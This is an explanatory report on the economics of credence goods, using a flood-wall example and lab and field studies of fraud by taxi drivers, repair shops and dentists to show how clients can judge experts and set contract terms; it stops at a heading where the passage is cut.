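# Credence goods, cheap talk and the choice of expert advisers

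## Why some advisers cannot be judged by their results

A credence good is a good or service whose buyer cannot tell, even after using it, whether it was the one he needed. Surgery, car repairs, legal work and financial advice are the usual examples. The seller is also the expert who tells the buyer what to buy, and since the 1970s economists have studied when such experts cheat, what discourages them, and what evidence buyers can still use. Two related theories deal with how experts try to win trust. Cheap talk theory covers messages that take no effort or money to send and commit the sender to nothing, while the theory of costly signals covers acts that a bad expert would find too difficult or expensive to copy. All of this work bears on the problem of choosing an expert without the expertise to judge the choice. In this report, the client is whoever has to make that choice, such as a patient,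 a company or an electorate. The adviser is whoever knows more and recommends or acts, such as a surgeon, an engineering firm or possibly an AI system.

### A wall against a flood

A town has to build a flood wall, and its council has decided that the wall should hold back every flood up to the size that comes, on average, once in a hundred years. An engineer works out how high the wall must be from river records, the shape of the valley and a good deal of judgement. If the right height is four metres, the engineer could still recommend three or six, and nobody on the council could tell that the height was wrong.

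Time usually does not show whether an adviser's recommendation was right. A town that builds a six-metre flood wall when four metres would have been enough stays dry and never learns that it paid for two metres it did not need. A three-metre wall looks just as good until a flood rises above three metres.

The council learns little by waiting, as some made-up figures show. Suppose that in any one year the chance of a flood above three metres is 2%, above four metres 1%, and above six metres 0.1%. The chance of staying dry for twenty years is then 67% with a three-metre wall, 82% with a four-metre wall, and 98% with a six-metre wall. A council that began with even odds on whether its wall was right or too low, and then saw twenty dry years, should be only 55% confident that the wall was right. A flood would not prove the engineer wrong either. Starting from the same even odds, a council whose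 town flooded should put the chance that the wall was too low at about 65%, because a flood larger than the one it chose to guard against can top a wall of the correct height. And if the region's towns ranked engineers by dry years alone, the engineer who always builds too high would rank first.

Similar situations arise in real infrastructure projects. Dulleck, Gong and Li (2015), in *Contracting for Infrastructure Projects as Credence Goods*, start from the observation that urban and regional governments usually lack the expertise to specify large projects fully, so the contractors who bid for the work also advise on the design. The firm that advises the town on how much concrete it needs therefore also hopes to sell it the concrete.

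### Search, experience and credence

The idea of a credence good grew out of a distinction between search and experience qualities, which the economist Phillip Nelson drew in a 1970 paper and restated in *Advertising as Information* (1974). Buyers can determine a search quality, such as the style of a dress, by inspecting the product before they buy it. They discover an experience quality, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only after buying. Nelson cared about the distinction because it determines how much power buyers have over sellers. A shopper can see for herself that a dress does not match its advertisement, so the seller gains little by lying, beyond luring her into a wasted trip. A shopper who dislikes the tuna has already paid for it. Her main remaining power is to buy another brand next time, and Nelson argues that this threat provides most of the discipline on sellers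 when it comes to experience qualities.

The threat works only if the buyer notices that something was wrong. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added a class of goods for which he does not notice, which they called "credence" goods. They wanted to explain why unnecessary repairs seem to survive in markets with many mechanics, when competition from honest rivals ought to ruin anyone who sells them.

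Karni returned to the argument much later in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020), which identifies the two conditions that produce the result. First, the supplier can assess what service the customer needs, but the customer cannot. Second, it is cheaper for one party to do both the diagnosis and the repair than for two parties to split them. A mechanic who has taken the gearbox apart to find the fault may as well mend it. The person who prescribes the work therefore also profits from it, and a customer who wants an independent view has to pay for the gearbox to be taken apart again. Most customers of a dishonest mechanic never seek a second opinion. Their car runs, so they know the repair was sufficient, but they cannot tell whether it was necessary.

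Winand Emons gives two examples in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*. Brake shoes that a mechanic replaces too early work as well as those he replaces on time, so good brakes afterwards do not show that the work was needed. A wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was sound at the last check-up, so the pain does not show that the dentist neglected anything. Both problems apply to the flood wall.

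The town's wall is a credence good. Let *q* be the height the town needs and *b* the height it gets. The town's benefit is a fixed amount *v* if *b* is at least *q* and zero otherwise, so any height above *q* adds nothing. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast this with experience goods, where more quality always means more value to the buyer and where, at given prices, he can say which quality he prefers. A wine drinker can decide that a better bottle is not worth the extra money. The town cannot make the same judgement about the fifth and sixth metres of wall, because whether they add anything depends on *q*, which only the engineer knows.

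These labels apply to individual qualities rather than whole products, and one product usually has qualities of more than one kind. The wall's facing stone is a search quality. Whether the wall seeps during ordinary spring high water is an experience quality, which the town will know within a year or two. Only the height is a credence quality. The town can therefore be rightly satisfied with everything it can check about the engineer's work and still not know whether the height, the expensive part of the decision, was right.

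Economists use the term "credence good" for two situations, both of which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter trace to the 1973 paper. In the milder one, the client, like the car owner, can see whether his problem was solved but not what solving it required. In the more severe one, he cannot even see whether it was solved. The standard examples are organic food, low-emission electricity and tuna caught by methods that spare dolphins. The shopper knows what she wants but never finds out whether she got it. The same can of tuna is therefore an experience good for its taste and a credence good for its effect on dolphins. In the milder situation, a client who sees that the problem persists can sue or refuse to pay. In the more severe one, payments and penalties cannot depend on the result, because the client never observes it.

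For most of its life, the flood wall belongs to the harsher kind. Until the great flood comes, the council cannot see whether its wall would hold or whether a lower one would have been enough. Unlike the tuna shopper, it also did not know what to ask for. Much of the theory assumes the buyer is in the car owner's position, so a remedy that works for car repairs may fail for flood walls because the council has no result to observe.

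### Competence and motive

There are two reasons to doubt the engineer when she recommends six metres. She may lack the competence to work out the right height, or she may know the right height but have a motive to recommend another, perhaps because her fee is a percentage of the construction cost. Evidence that removes one doubt usually does not reduce the other.

Suppose the council learns that the engineer has an excellent degree in hydrology and has forecast the river's spring level to within a few centimetres for ten years. It now has good reason to think that she can find the right height, but no reason to think that she will report it. If her motive is bad, her skill makes things worse, because she knows how much height she can add without making another engineer suspicious. Now suppose instead that the council learns that she works for a flat fee, has turned down a bribe and owns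 no shares in cement. That is decent evidence about her motive, but it doesn't show whether she can estimate a hundred-year flood from forty years of records. An honest engineer who gets that estimate wrong will sincerely recommend the wrong height.

Evidence about an adviser's motives can also show less than it appears to. An engineer whose own house stands behind the wall has a strong reason not to build it too low, but no comparable reason not to build it too high, because she benefits from the extra safety and the whole town pays for it.

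The council also cannot tell from the recommendation why the engineer made it. If she recommends a six-metre flood defence when four metres would be enough, the reason could be greed, a mistake, or fear that people will blame her for a flood but never for overspending. Each cause needs a different remedy. Hiring a better-trained engineer helps against mistakes, while changing the contract helps against greed. A council that confuses the two may replace an honest engineer who makes mistakes with a skilled one who cheats.

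The economics of credence goods is mostly about experts' motives. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, the survey that gave the field a common model, assume that the expert can identify what the customer needs. In a footnote they set aside experts who differ in ability and experts who skimp on the diagnosis. They consider these problems less specific to credence goods, but no less important. That is a fair way to build a model, but a client who applies its conclusions has to judge the expert's competence separately.

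Field evidence rarely separates misjudgment cleanly from dishonesty. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study which found that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. If surgeons operated too often only because they misjudged cases, they would probably misjudge their colleagues' families about as often. The gap therefore suggests that surgeons behave differently with patients who cannot check their advice. This is not proof, because medical families may be healthier or may decline operations that a surgeon recommends in good faith.

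### Types, actions and equilibrium

Game theory distinguishes an adviser's hidden type from her hidden actions. A hidden type is a fact about her that exists before anyone hires her, such as how well she understands rivers or whether she would take a commission from the cement works. A hidden action is something she does after she is hired that the client cannot see. For example, the client may not know whether she surveyed the river bed for two weeks or one afternoon. Competence and motive are both part of her type, though each shows in her actions.

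The best-known study of hidden types is George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad but buyers do not, so buyers offer a price suited to the average car, and the owners of good cars withdraw from the market. Chiu and Karni point out that the credence problem starts instead from the client's inability to assess his own need. The engineer knows something about the town that the council does not, and she could exploit it even if all engineers were identical and the council knew everything about them.

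An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, from which no party gains by departing alone. It need not be a good outcome. Suppose every engineer in the region adds a needless metre to each wall, and the council knows this but pays anyway because refusing would leave it with no wall, which would be worse. An engineer who left out the extra metre would earn less on the job and win no new business, because no council could tell that she had done so. Neither the council nor any single engineer gains by changing alone, so the padding continues.

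Whether experts can be honest in equilibrium depends on the model's assumptions. Chiu and Karni model two competing repair shops with queues of waiting customers, some of whom find it more burdensome than others to seek another opinion, and prove that no fraud-free equilibrium exists. Dulleck and Kerschbamer find honest equilibria under assumptions that include customers being all alike and going ahead with the work once they have a diagnosis. These results do not contradict each other, but they are a reason to be wary of general claims that markets do or do not keep experts honest.

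Equilibria also differ in what the client can learn about the adviser. In a separating equilibrium, good and bad types send different signals, so the client can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, they send the same signal and the client learns nothing about which type it has hired. Suppose seven engineers in ten are honest, and all ten assure the council that they have only the town's interests at heart. After hearing this from its engineer, the council should still think there is a 70% chance that she is honest. An offer to work for a flat fee might separate the types if dishonest engineers could profit from padding only when their fee was a percentage of the cost. But if a dishonest engineer can accept the flat fee and collect a secret commission on the cement, she will make the same offer, and the types will pool again.

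### Advisers and rulers

The council is the engineer's client, and the townspeople are in much the same position with the council. *Living with Ignorance*, a philosophical essay, treats client and lawyer, and citizen and politician, as examples of the same situation, in which one side knows less than the other and both know it. Economists came to the comparison late. In *Credence goods in the literature*, Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) could name only two studies, both theoretical, that treated politicians as credence-good experts.

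One of these began as a working paper, *Expert Politicians, Electoral Control, and Fiscal Restraints* (Dulleck and Wigger, 2012). Each term the state needs some minimum budget, which only the politician can observe. Voters see what she spends and whether public affairs went well, and they get nothing from money spent above the minimum, just as the town gets nothing from the sixth metre. The politician likes large budgets. If she wanted what the voters want, Dulleck and Wigger note, her better information would not be a problem. Voters can threaten to remove her if she spends above a certain level, but in quiet years she can spend more than the state needs and still stay below that level. In an emergency, when the state needs more than that level, she expects to lose office whatever she does, so she takes the largest budget she can.

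So far, rulers and advisers pose the same problem, and elections add little information when results are slow. If a town's flood wall is too low and floodwater has a 2% chance of rising above it each year, the chance of this happening within a four-year term is about 8%. Most councils that approve such a wall will therefore face the voters before any flood has exposed the mistake.

The difference is that a client can ignore advice. In the model of Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, the customer sees the posted prices and may walk away before any diagnosis. The council can likewise decline the engineer's advice, ask someone else, or build four metres against her recommendation. The voters in Dulleck and Wigger's model must pay for whatever budget the politician sets, and they can respond only at the next election, after she has spent the money. The freedom to ignore an adviser is less useful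 than it seems to a client who cannot tell when to use it, but it does limit what the adviser can take, because a client who expects the worst can stay away. A town that commits in advance to building whatever the engineer orders gives up that protection, and is then in the same position as citizens under a government.

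## Working out how an adviser could cheat unnoticed

A client who cannot judge advice can still work out where an adviser would profit from giving bad advice. Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish three ways an expert can cheat. She can give the client less than he needs (undertreatment), give him more than he needs (overtreatment), or bill him for more than she gave (overcharging). Some of these are much easier for the client to notice than others.

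### Three frauds on one wall

Suppose again that the town needs a wall of four metres. If the engineer recommends three and the town builds three, she has undertreated the town. In car repair, this is the fraud that clients notice, because the car still doesn't run. The council gets no such sign until water comes over the top, and even then it can't be sure she cheated, because a four-metre wall might have failed too.

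A six-metre wall is overtreatment, but the council can't tell that from the finished wall. It might notice that the next town downstream built only four metres, but the engineer can always reply, correctly, that valleys differ.

It is difficult to overcharge for the height of a wall, which anyone can measure, but much easier to overcharge for what is below ground. Suppose the wall needs steel piles driven five metres into the river bank, and the contractor drives five-metre piles but bills the town for eight. The town gets exactly the wall it needs but pays for three metres of steel per pile that were never supplied. For a few days, an inspector could easily catch the fraud by measuring the piles on the lorry, but once they are in the ground, checking them is expensive.

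Under- and overtreatment waste labour and materials. Overcharging only moves money from the client to the expert, at least at first. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that it causes waste later, if people who remember a large bill put off their next car repair or medical check-up.

The fraud a client should look for depends on what he can check. Dulleck and Kerschbamer ask the reader to imagine owning a dishonest garage. The customer cannot watch the work, but he will pay only if the car runs afterwards. The most profitable plan is to announce a major repair, do the minor one that the car needs, and bill for the major one. Doing the major repair would use up parts and labour without raising the bill. Needless work becomes worth doing only when the customer can check what the garage did, for example by asking to see the old parts.

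The council can apply the same reasoning to each part of the wall by asking whether a shortfall would show and whether anyone can check what the contractor delivered. It can measure everything above ground, so there it should worry about an engineer who recommends too much. It should worry more about being billed for work that wasn't done below ground, where the work is harder to check.

### A market with no safeguards

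Dulleck and colleagues assigned numbers to this situation for a laboratory experiment, and other researchers have since reused them. A client has either a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and does not know which. He gains 10 if it is solved and nothing otherwise. The expert can provide a full remedy, which costs her 6 and solves either problem, or a cheap one, which costs her 2 and solves only the small problem.

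The expert first posts two prices in whole units, one for each remedy. The client sees the prices and decides whether to consult her. If he stays away, he gets 1.6. If he consults her, she learns for certain which problem he has, then chooses a remedy and which of the two prices to charge. Afterwards the client knows what he paid and whether his problem is gone, but he has no way to check which remedy he received (no verifiability). The expert has no duty to solve his problem (no liability).

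Suppose the expert posts prices of 6 and 8. Her options then look like this:

| What the expert does | Her profit | Client's gain, small problem | Client's gain, big problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap remedy, low price | 4 | 4 | −6 |
| Cheap remedy, high price | 6 | 2 | −8 |
| Full remedy, low price | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Full remedy, high price | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The adviser's profit does not depend on what is wrong with the client. At any pair of prices, she earns most by giving the cheap remedy and charging the high price. The client learns little from the outcome. If he gains 2, he may have had a big problem that she treated honestly, a small problem and needless work, or a small problem and a false bill. Only a client who has a big problem and gets the cheap remedy finds out that something went wrong.

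If the expert were honest at these prices, she and the client would each gain 3 on average. If she cheats, she gains 6 and he loses 3 on average.

A client who foresees this will ignore the low price, since the expert will never charge it. He knows he will get the cheap remedy, which works half the time, so he expects a visit to be worth 5 minus the high price. Staying away is worth 1.6, so he goes in only if the high price is 3.4 or less, which in whole units means 3. At that price he expects to gain 2 and the expert gains 1, for a total of 3. Honest treatment would have produced a total of 6, because the remedies would have cost 4 on average and every client's problem would have been solved.

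The whole loss of 3 comes from undertreatment. For a client with a big problem, the full remedy costs 4 more than the cheap one and creates 10 in value, so withholding it loses 6. Half of all clients have a big problem, which makes the average loss 3 per client. False bills do not reduce the total directly, because the adviser gains what the client loses.

Whether anyone trades on these terms depends on what the expert gets without trading. In the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, she also gets 1.6 when no trade takes place, which is more than the profit of 1 she could make at a price of 3. At any higher price, a client who expects fraud stays away, so the market closes. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) uses the same costs and values, but four experts compete and an expert without clients earns nothing. Trade still takes place there at a price of 3, but nobody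 with a big problem gets it solved.

The closed market is also bad for the expert. If she could commit to treating clients honestly, she could charge 8 for either remedy, earn 4 on average and leave the client with 2, and both would be better off than if they didn't trade. Even an expert who intends to be honest loses this business, because the client cannot know her intentions. At a price of 8, it would make sense for him to go in only if he believed that at least 92% of experts give the full remedy to people who need it.

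Staying away can be harmful. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that leaving a cancerous growth untreated is very different from leaving a benign one, and a town on a flood plain remains at risk if it builds nothing. Suppose that staying away costs the client 5 instead of giving him 1.6. He would then pay a lone expert up to 10 for a remedy he knows has only an even chance of working. The freedom to walk away therefore protects clients who badly need help much less than those who can do without it.

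### What people did in the laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues had 96 students play the version without safeguards for 16 rounds, half as clients and half as experts, with real money at stake. Clients entered the market 45% of the time, although they would have had no reason to if all the experts were selfish. More than a quarter of the experts gave the right remedy in every round, while a similar share always gave the cheap one and charged the high price.

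The clients would still have done better to stay away. Experts undertreated 53% of the clients who had a big problem. When a client had a small problem and the expert could have charged a lower price, the expert overcharged 88% of the time. Clients earned an average of 1.00 per round, including the rounds in which they stayed away and collected 1.6, so they must have earned only about 0.3 per round when they traded.

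Clients reacted to fraud when they could see it. In the versions where experts were free to undertreat, clients went back into the market 57% of the time if an expert had just solved their problem, and 32% of the time if they had just been undertreated. But clients learned slowly. A client with a small problem cannot be undertreated, so even the worst expert left clients satisfied half the time.

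Erlei has tested what happens when clients are more suspicious. In one part of his study, copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, played both clients and experts in 40 simulated markets for each set of rules. Without safeguards, no AI client approached an expert. The AI experts had all set the high price above 3, and the AI clients expected them to cheat. Human clients are more trusting, which exposes them to fraud but also lets them find honest experts. Newer models might well behave differently.

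### Experiments where the researchers knew the answer

Records from real markets show that money affects what experts recommend. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite a study of the US Medicare programme in which doctors who were not radiologists ordered many more MRI scans once they owned a scanner and could bill for its use. But such records do not show which patients needed a scan, and owning a scanner may also lead doctors to order useful scans they would otherwise have skipped. To measure fraud, researchers need cases where they know the right answer and the expert thinks the client doesn't.

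Taxi rides are well suited to studying this kind of cheating, because researchers can check the route against a map and the price against a fare table. *What Drives Taxi Drivers* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011) reports a field experiment on fraud in which undercover passengers took 348 rides on 16 routes through Athens. *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) describes the three roles they played. A "local" named the destination in Greek. A "non-local" Greek added that he did not know the city. A "foreigner" said the same in English, which suggested that he did not know the national fare rules either.

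*The Economics of Credence Goods – a Survey of Recent Lab and Field Experiments* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017) describes how researchers checked taxi drivers' routes and fares. Three passengers, each playing a different role, left the same taxi stand for the same destination at almost the same time, so that all three met the same traffic and weather. Each carried a GPS logger. The researchers measured detours against the shortest of the three rides and calculated the correct fare by applying the official tariff to the recorded route.

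Drivers cheated passengers mainly where the passengers lacked the knowledge to catch them. They took significantly longer detours with foreigners and out-of-town Greeks than with locals, but they did not take foreigners further out of the way than out-of-town Greeks. However, they overcharged 23% of the foreigners and only 6% of the Greeks. A false fare also cost the passenger more, about 3 euros on average, compared with less than 1 euro for the detours.

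About 45% of the drivers took at least a short detour, according to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, and some of them surely just misjudged the way. But a driver who doesn't know the way should get lost with locals too, so the difference between roles, unlike the count alone, suggests that some detours were deliberate. The motive for taking foreigners on detours is less clear. Kerschbamer and Sutter concede that drivers may have been readier to cheat an outsider, regardless of what he knew about fares. The measure can also miss detours, because it counts the shortest of the three rides as direct even if all three drivers took the long way round.

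Even so, most drivers were honest. Drivers charged 77% of the foreigners the correct fare, although they would have kept every extra euro and had no reason to expect to see these passengers again.

Balafoutas advises clients to avoid looking clueless, for instance by mentioning a doctor in the family, even an invented one. Asking for honesty seems to work less well. In Bindra and Pearce's *The effect of priming on fraud*, 40 testers took 600 taxi rides in Vienna using different scripts, and the script meant to bring honesty to mind raised fares by 5.5% through overcharging. Passengers who bring up honesty may sound unable to check the fare, though the result does not establish that.

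#### Faults that the researchers made themselves

Researchers can know which repair is needed if they cause the fault themselves. For *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers* (2016), Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter did this with computers. Undercover customers took machines with the same defective memory module to 61 repair shops in Austria, according to Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016). They all used the same script, except that half said they had insurance for the repair.

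The repair cost 80% more when the shop knew that an insurer would pay, according to the University of Cologne's *Expensive services for insured customers*. Kerschbamer and colleagues traced most of the difference to unneeded parts (overtreatment) and inflated working hours (overcharging). Every machine had the same fault, so insured customers had no greater need for parts or labour. Incompetence cannot easily explain the gap, because a technician who struggles to find a bad memory module should struggle equally whoever is paying. Some shops recommended replacing the whole computer, but according to Boing Boing these cases were rare and evenly spread between the two groups.

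Kerschbamer and colleagues surveyed repair shops about the higher bills, and the shops' main explanation was that insured customers care less about keeping costs down. This suggests the shops were responding to how closely someone would look at the bill. A town may be like the insured customer when its national government pays for its flood wall.

#### Clients who needed nothing

Overtreatment is easiest to identify when a patient needs no treatment. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a 2020 study by Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel in which one patient who needed no dental work visited 180 dentists in Switzerland. Fifty of them, or 27.8%, recommended treatment. This design could not detect undertreatment, because there was nothing to treat, and counting recommendations cannot show whether dentists bill accurately.

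The study counted every recommendation as fraud, which is probably too harsh, because a cautious dentist might sincerely want to fill a tooth that a colleague would leave alone. But dentists recommended needless treatment significantly more often when the patient had low socio-economic status. The teeth were the same, so caution alone does not explain the difference.

Estimates of overtreatment are higher in car repair. Henry Schneider's 2012 field experiment, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer also summarise, used undercover visits to mechanics and found that more than half of the repairs the mechanics carried out were unnecessary. The US Department of Transportation had earlier put the national share at about half. Overcharging in the narrow sense seems much rarer. Kerschbamer and Sutter report a study of 134 German garages, based on visits by the country's automobile association, in which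 4.5% charged for a repair they had not done.

That pattern would make sense if motorists can often check whether a garage replaced a part but seldom whether the part needed replacing. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies come from different countries and used different methods. A laboratory study by Beck and others offers similar evidence. When 96 car mechanics played the experts in the game described above, they were more inclined to overtreat than students were, although the difference faded over more rounds. Kerschbamer and Sutter suggest that mechanics bring the habit from work, where doing too little leads to trouble but doing too much usually goes unnoticed.

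In an Indian study that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite, researchers sent people whose circumstances they knew to ask agents about life insurance. In one setting, only 5% of the recommendations suited the customer. The agents commonly recommended products that paid them higher commissions.

### Where nobody knows the right answer

The researchers could catch taxi drivers cheating because they could work out what a ride should cost from a map and a fare table, and they knew what was wrong with the computers because they had broken them themselves. Overtreatment by dentists is harder to prove. Only a dentist can certify that a patient needs no treatment, so a study that accuses dentists of overtreatment relies on one dentist's opinion against another's.

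Researchers cannot plant a known right answer in the flood wall case. Forty years of records cannot establish a real river's true hundred-year flood, and ten honest engineers would probably recommend several different wall heights. If one of them recommends five metres, no researcher can mark her answer right or wrong.

Part of the method still works with engineers. In Athens and in the Austrian repair shops, much of the evidence came from changing one fact about the client and seeing whether the service changed. Researchers could send identical river records to forty engineering firms, ask each for a wall that would hold back the hundred-year flood, and tell half of them that the town would pay and half that the national government would. Suppose the firms recommended 4.5 metres on average when the town was paying and 5.5 metres when the government was. Because the river and the required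 level of protection would be the same in both cases, researchers could conclude that the extra metre came from something other than hydrology, even without knowing the right height.

Such a comparison reveals only the part of the error that changes with the client. If every firm greedily adds a metre to every wall, both groups of recommendations contain the extra metre and the difference between them does not show it. The comparison also misses honest mistakes that a whole profession shares, even serious ones, such as an error in a flood formula that every engineer learned from the same textbook.

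It would also be hard to keep the test secret. Nobody can pretend to be a town about to spend millions on a wall in the way that a passenger can pretend to be a stranger in Athens for twenty minutes. Firms that knew the project was hypothetical would have no money to gain by padding it, and firms that didn't know would have to do months of work for a client that did not exist.

These tests are also limited to simple problems, such as a broken memory module or a ride across town, because the tester must know the right answer. Difficult problems leave honest experts more room for error and give dishonest ones a better excuse. An engineer who adds two metres to a flood wall can point to a short flood record and a changing climate, and testers can't plant a fault to find out whether she believes the extra height is needed.

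## Setting terms that make honest advice pay

In the market without safeguards, the client could protect himself only by staying away. A client who can write the contract has more options. He can hold the expert liable for the result, insist on seeing the work, or agree prices that earn her the same profit whichever remedy she provides. He can also hire one person to diagnose the problem and another to fix it, or pay for a second opinion. Each of these safeguards prevents some kinds of cheating but not others, and some do harm in the wrong setting.

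### Equal profit on every remedy

Under verifiability, the client can see which remedy he received but not whether he needed it. Restorers of historic cars, for example, usually photograph each step of the work. The expert can no longer bill for work she didn't do, but she can still choose the wrong remedy. The client can work out from her prices which remedy she will prefer. In the running example, the cheap remedy costs her 2 to provide and the full remedy costs her 6. A solved problem is worth 10 to the client, and half of all clients need the full remedy.

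| Prices (cheap, full) | Her profit on the cheap remedy | Her profit on the full remedy | What she does | Client's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 8 | 4 | 2 | Always gives the cheap remedy | −1 |
| 4 and 9 | 2 | 3 | Always gives the full remedy | 1 |
| 6 and 10 | 4 | 4 | Has no reason to mistreat anyone | 2 |

Prices of 6 and 10 differ by 4, as the costs do, so the expert earns 4 whichever treatment she prescribes. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call these equal mark-ups. If the price gap were smaller, she would earn more by undertreating, and if it were larger, by overtreating.

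A selfish expert would choose prices that give her the same profit on either remedy. A client who expects the cheap remedy every time will pay at most 3, which leaves the expert a profit of 1. A client who expects the full remedy every time will pay at most 8, which leaves a profit of 2. A client who expects honest treatment will pay 6 for the cheap remedy and 10 for the full one, and the expert earns 4 on either.

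An engineer who takes 10% of the construction cost has unequal mark-ups across designs. If each metre of a flood wall's height costs a million euros, she earns an extra 200,000 euros by recommending six metres instead of four. The council can remove this incentive to recommend a higher wall by paying a fee that covers her costs and leaves her the same profit at any height.

Equal mark-ups work only if the client knows what each remedy costs the expert, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit is a very strong assumption. They suggest that the uniform hourly rate in many garages may be a form of equal mark-up, but this holds only when the garage is busy. When the mechanic would otherwise be idle, a needless hour is almost pure profit. Equal mark-ups also give the expert no reason to be honest. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that she does the right thing when she earns the same either way, so even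 a small commission from a parts supplier could change her choice.

### Liability for the result

If the client cannot see the work but the expert must solve his problem (liability), she gives the cheapest remedy that works and charges the higher of her two prices. The dishonest garage owner is in this position when the customer pays only if the car runs.

The client foresees this and looks only at the higher price. He will accept up to 8, which leaves him 2. The remedies cost the expert 4 on average, so she earns 4. Together they gain 6, the same as if she were honest. Without safeguards they would gain at most 3. The billing is still dishonest, because a client with a small problem pays for a big one. But the expert could post a single price of 8 for both remedies, earn the same, and have nothing to lie about. Dulleck and Kerschbamer offer this as an explanation for fixed prices in expert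 services, such as the fixed sum for which American health maintenance organisations treat each member.

A single price for both remedies is dangerous unless the expert is liable for failing to solve the problem. At a price of 8, an expert without that liability earns 6 by giving the cheap remedy and 2 by giving the full one. Patients have complained that health maintenance organisations withhold expensive treatment, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that these organisations have sought relief from liability and sometimes won it. They also mention a more innocent explanation, that the organisations skip only wasteful treatment that ordinary insurance would have covered.

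The right prices depend on what the client can see and enforce. If he can see the work but cannot enforce the result, he should want the prices of the remedies to differ by as much as their costs. If he can enforce the result but not see the work, he should want one price for all remedies. If he can do both, he only needs prices that earn the expert no more on the full remedy than on the cheap one. Taxi fares come close to this, because the fixed charge at the start of each ride rewards the driver for taking many passengers instead of taking one on a longer route than necessary.

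Liability is much weaker in practice than in the model. A bad repair may hold for months, and a warranty long enough to catch it also covers breakdowns that the mechanic didn't cause and gives the owner less reason to look after the car. A patient knows when he is still in pain but cannot prove it in court. Dulleck and colleagues add that if clients can sue only for doing too little, an expert who is unsure of her diagnosis has a reason to do too much.

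The flood wall shows how strong that last effect can be. Suppose the engineer must pay damages if water tops the wall within ten years. With the flood chances used earlier, she has an 18% chance of paying if she builds three metres, 10% if she builds the correct four, and 1% if she builds six. She would be about ten times as likely to owe damages if she built the correct wall as if she built the wasteful six-metre one. The council could instead make her liable for a faulty calculation, but then it would need another engineer to check it.

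### When the theory promises honest service

Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that experts will treat every client correctly, at no extra cost, if three conditions hold. Clients must all have the same risk of a big problem and value a solution equally. They must buy treatment from the expert who diagnosed them. The market must also have liability, verifiability or both. A lone expert then keeps the whole gain from trade, while competing experts pass it on to their clients.

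| What is missing | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Clients who are alike | An expert without competitors prices some clients out or treats them without a serious diagnosis |
| Clients who stay after the diagnosis | If they cannot see the work, some pay false bills or pay for two diagnoses |
| Liability only | Nothing, provided mark-ups are equal |
| Verifiability only | Nothing, provided there is one price |
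| Liability and verifiability | The expert gives the cheap remedy at the high price, or nobody trades |

When clients differ in their risk of having a large problem, an expert without competitors can use the quality of her advice to sort them. She sells careful diagnosis at a high price to clients who probably have a small problem. She offers the others the full remedy at a bargain price, without a careful diagnosis. The low-risk clients turn down the bargain because they probably don't need the full remedy. Dulleck and Kerschbamer compare this to computer sales, where some buyers go to a warehouse with a limited range and others pay a specialist dealer for advice.

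This sorting disappears when experts compete on price. But the authors concede that real clients are never all exactly alike, so the theorem is more useful as a list of things to check than as a reason to trust a market.

### Separate diagnosis and second opinions

An expert who sells only a diagnosis has no remedy to push, which is the reason for keeping doctors and pharmacies separate. In Japan, doctors often sell the drugs they prescribe. Toshiaki Iizuka's study, cited by Dulleck and colleagues, found that prescriptions there responded to doctors' profit margins, after accounting for patients' health.

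Separation removes the open motive to overtreat or undertreat, but the adviser may still take a secret commission from the seller. She may also skimp on the diagnosis, since she earns the same whether her survey takes an afternoon or a fortnight. Separation also doesn't stop a contractor from billing for eight-metre piles and driving five-metre ones.

Separating diagnosis from repair can also be expensive, if a second firm has to open the gearbox again. Dulleck and colleagues mention research on coronary artery disease in which combining diagnosis and treatment raised costs but, under some conditions, also improved patients' health. For the flood wall, separation should be cheap, because an engineer can calculate the height from river records and hand her drawings to a builder. The council can bar her from the building contract.

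Second opinions work by making exaggeration risky. Suppose experts are liable, clients cannot see the work, and fees are fixed at 4.4 for the cheap remedy and 6 for the full one. An expert who finds a small problem earns 2.4 if she says so. If she calls it big, she earns 4 when the client accepts and nothing when he leaves. Lying earns her more on average only if more than 60% of such clients accept.

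Not all clients will be that suspicious, because a second opinion costs money. If experts call half of all small problems big, a client who hears "big" has a one-in-three chance of having been lied to. If he has been, a second expert would tell him the truth half the time, and hearing it would save him 1.6. A second opinion is therefore worth only about 0.27 to him. If it costs that much, the market can settle with half the clients who hear "big" at their first visit going to a second expert, while experts still call half of all small problems big. Dulleck and Kerschbamer derive such equilibria for markets where experts cannot set their prices freely.

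The second expert in this example does not know that she is the second. If she knew that the client would accept whatever she said, she would call every small problem big. A client who wants a second opinion should therefore not reveal that he does not plan to seek a third.

When experts can set their own prices, cheap second opinions may leave clients worse off. Suppose liable experts compete and charge everyone 4, their average cost, and each diagnosis costs the client another 1, so he pays 5 in all. A newcomer now offers only the cheap remedy, at 2.5, and sends big problems elsewhere. A client who tries her first pays 4.75 on average, so everyone does. The other experts then see only big problems, which cost 6 each to solve, and must raise their price to 6. Even after competition pushes the price of the cheap remedy down to 2, the client pays 5.5 on average, because half of all clients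 now need two diagnoses.

The specialists in this market diagnose honestly because they lose every client whose case they call big. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that the single price breaks down in this way whenever diagnosis is cheap enough, which means below 2 with these numbers. They give the example of backyard garages that do minor repairs and leave the rest to certified dealers. If clients can see the work, prices can follow costs and the problem doesn't arise.

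### The laboratory test

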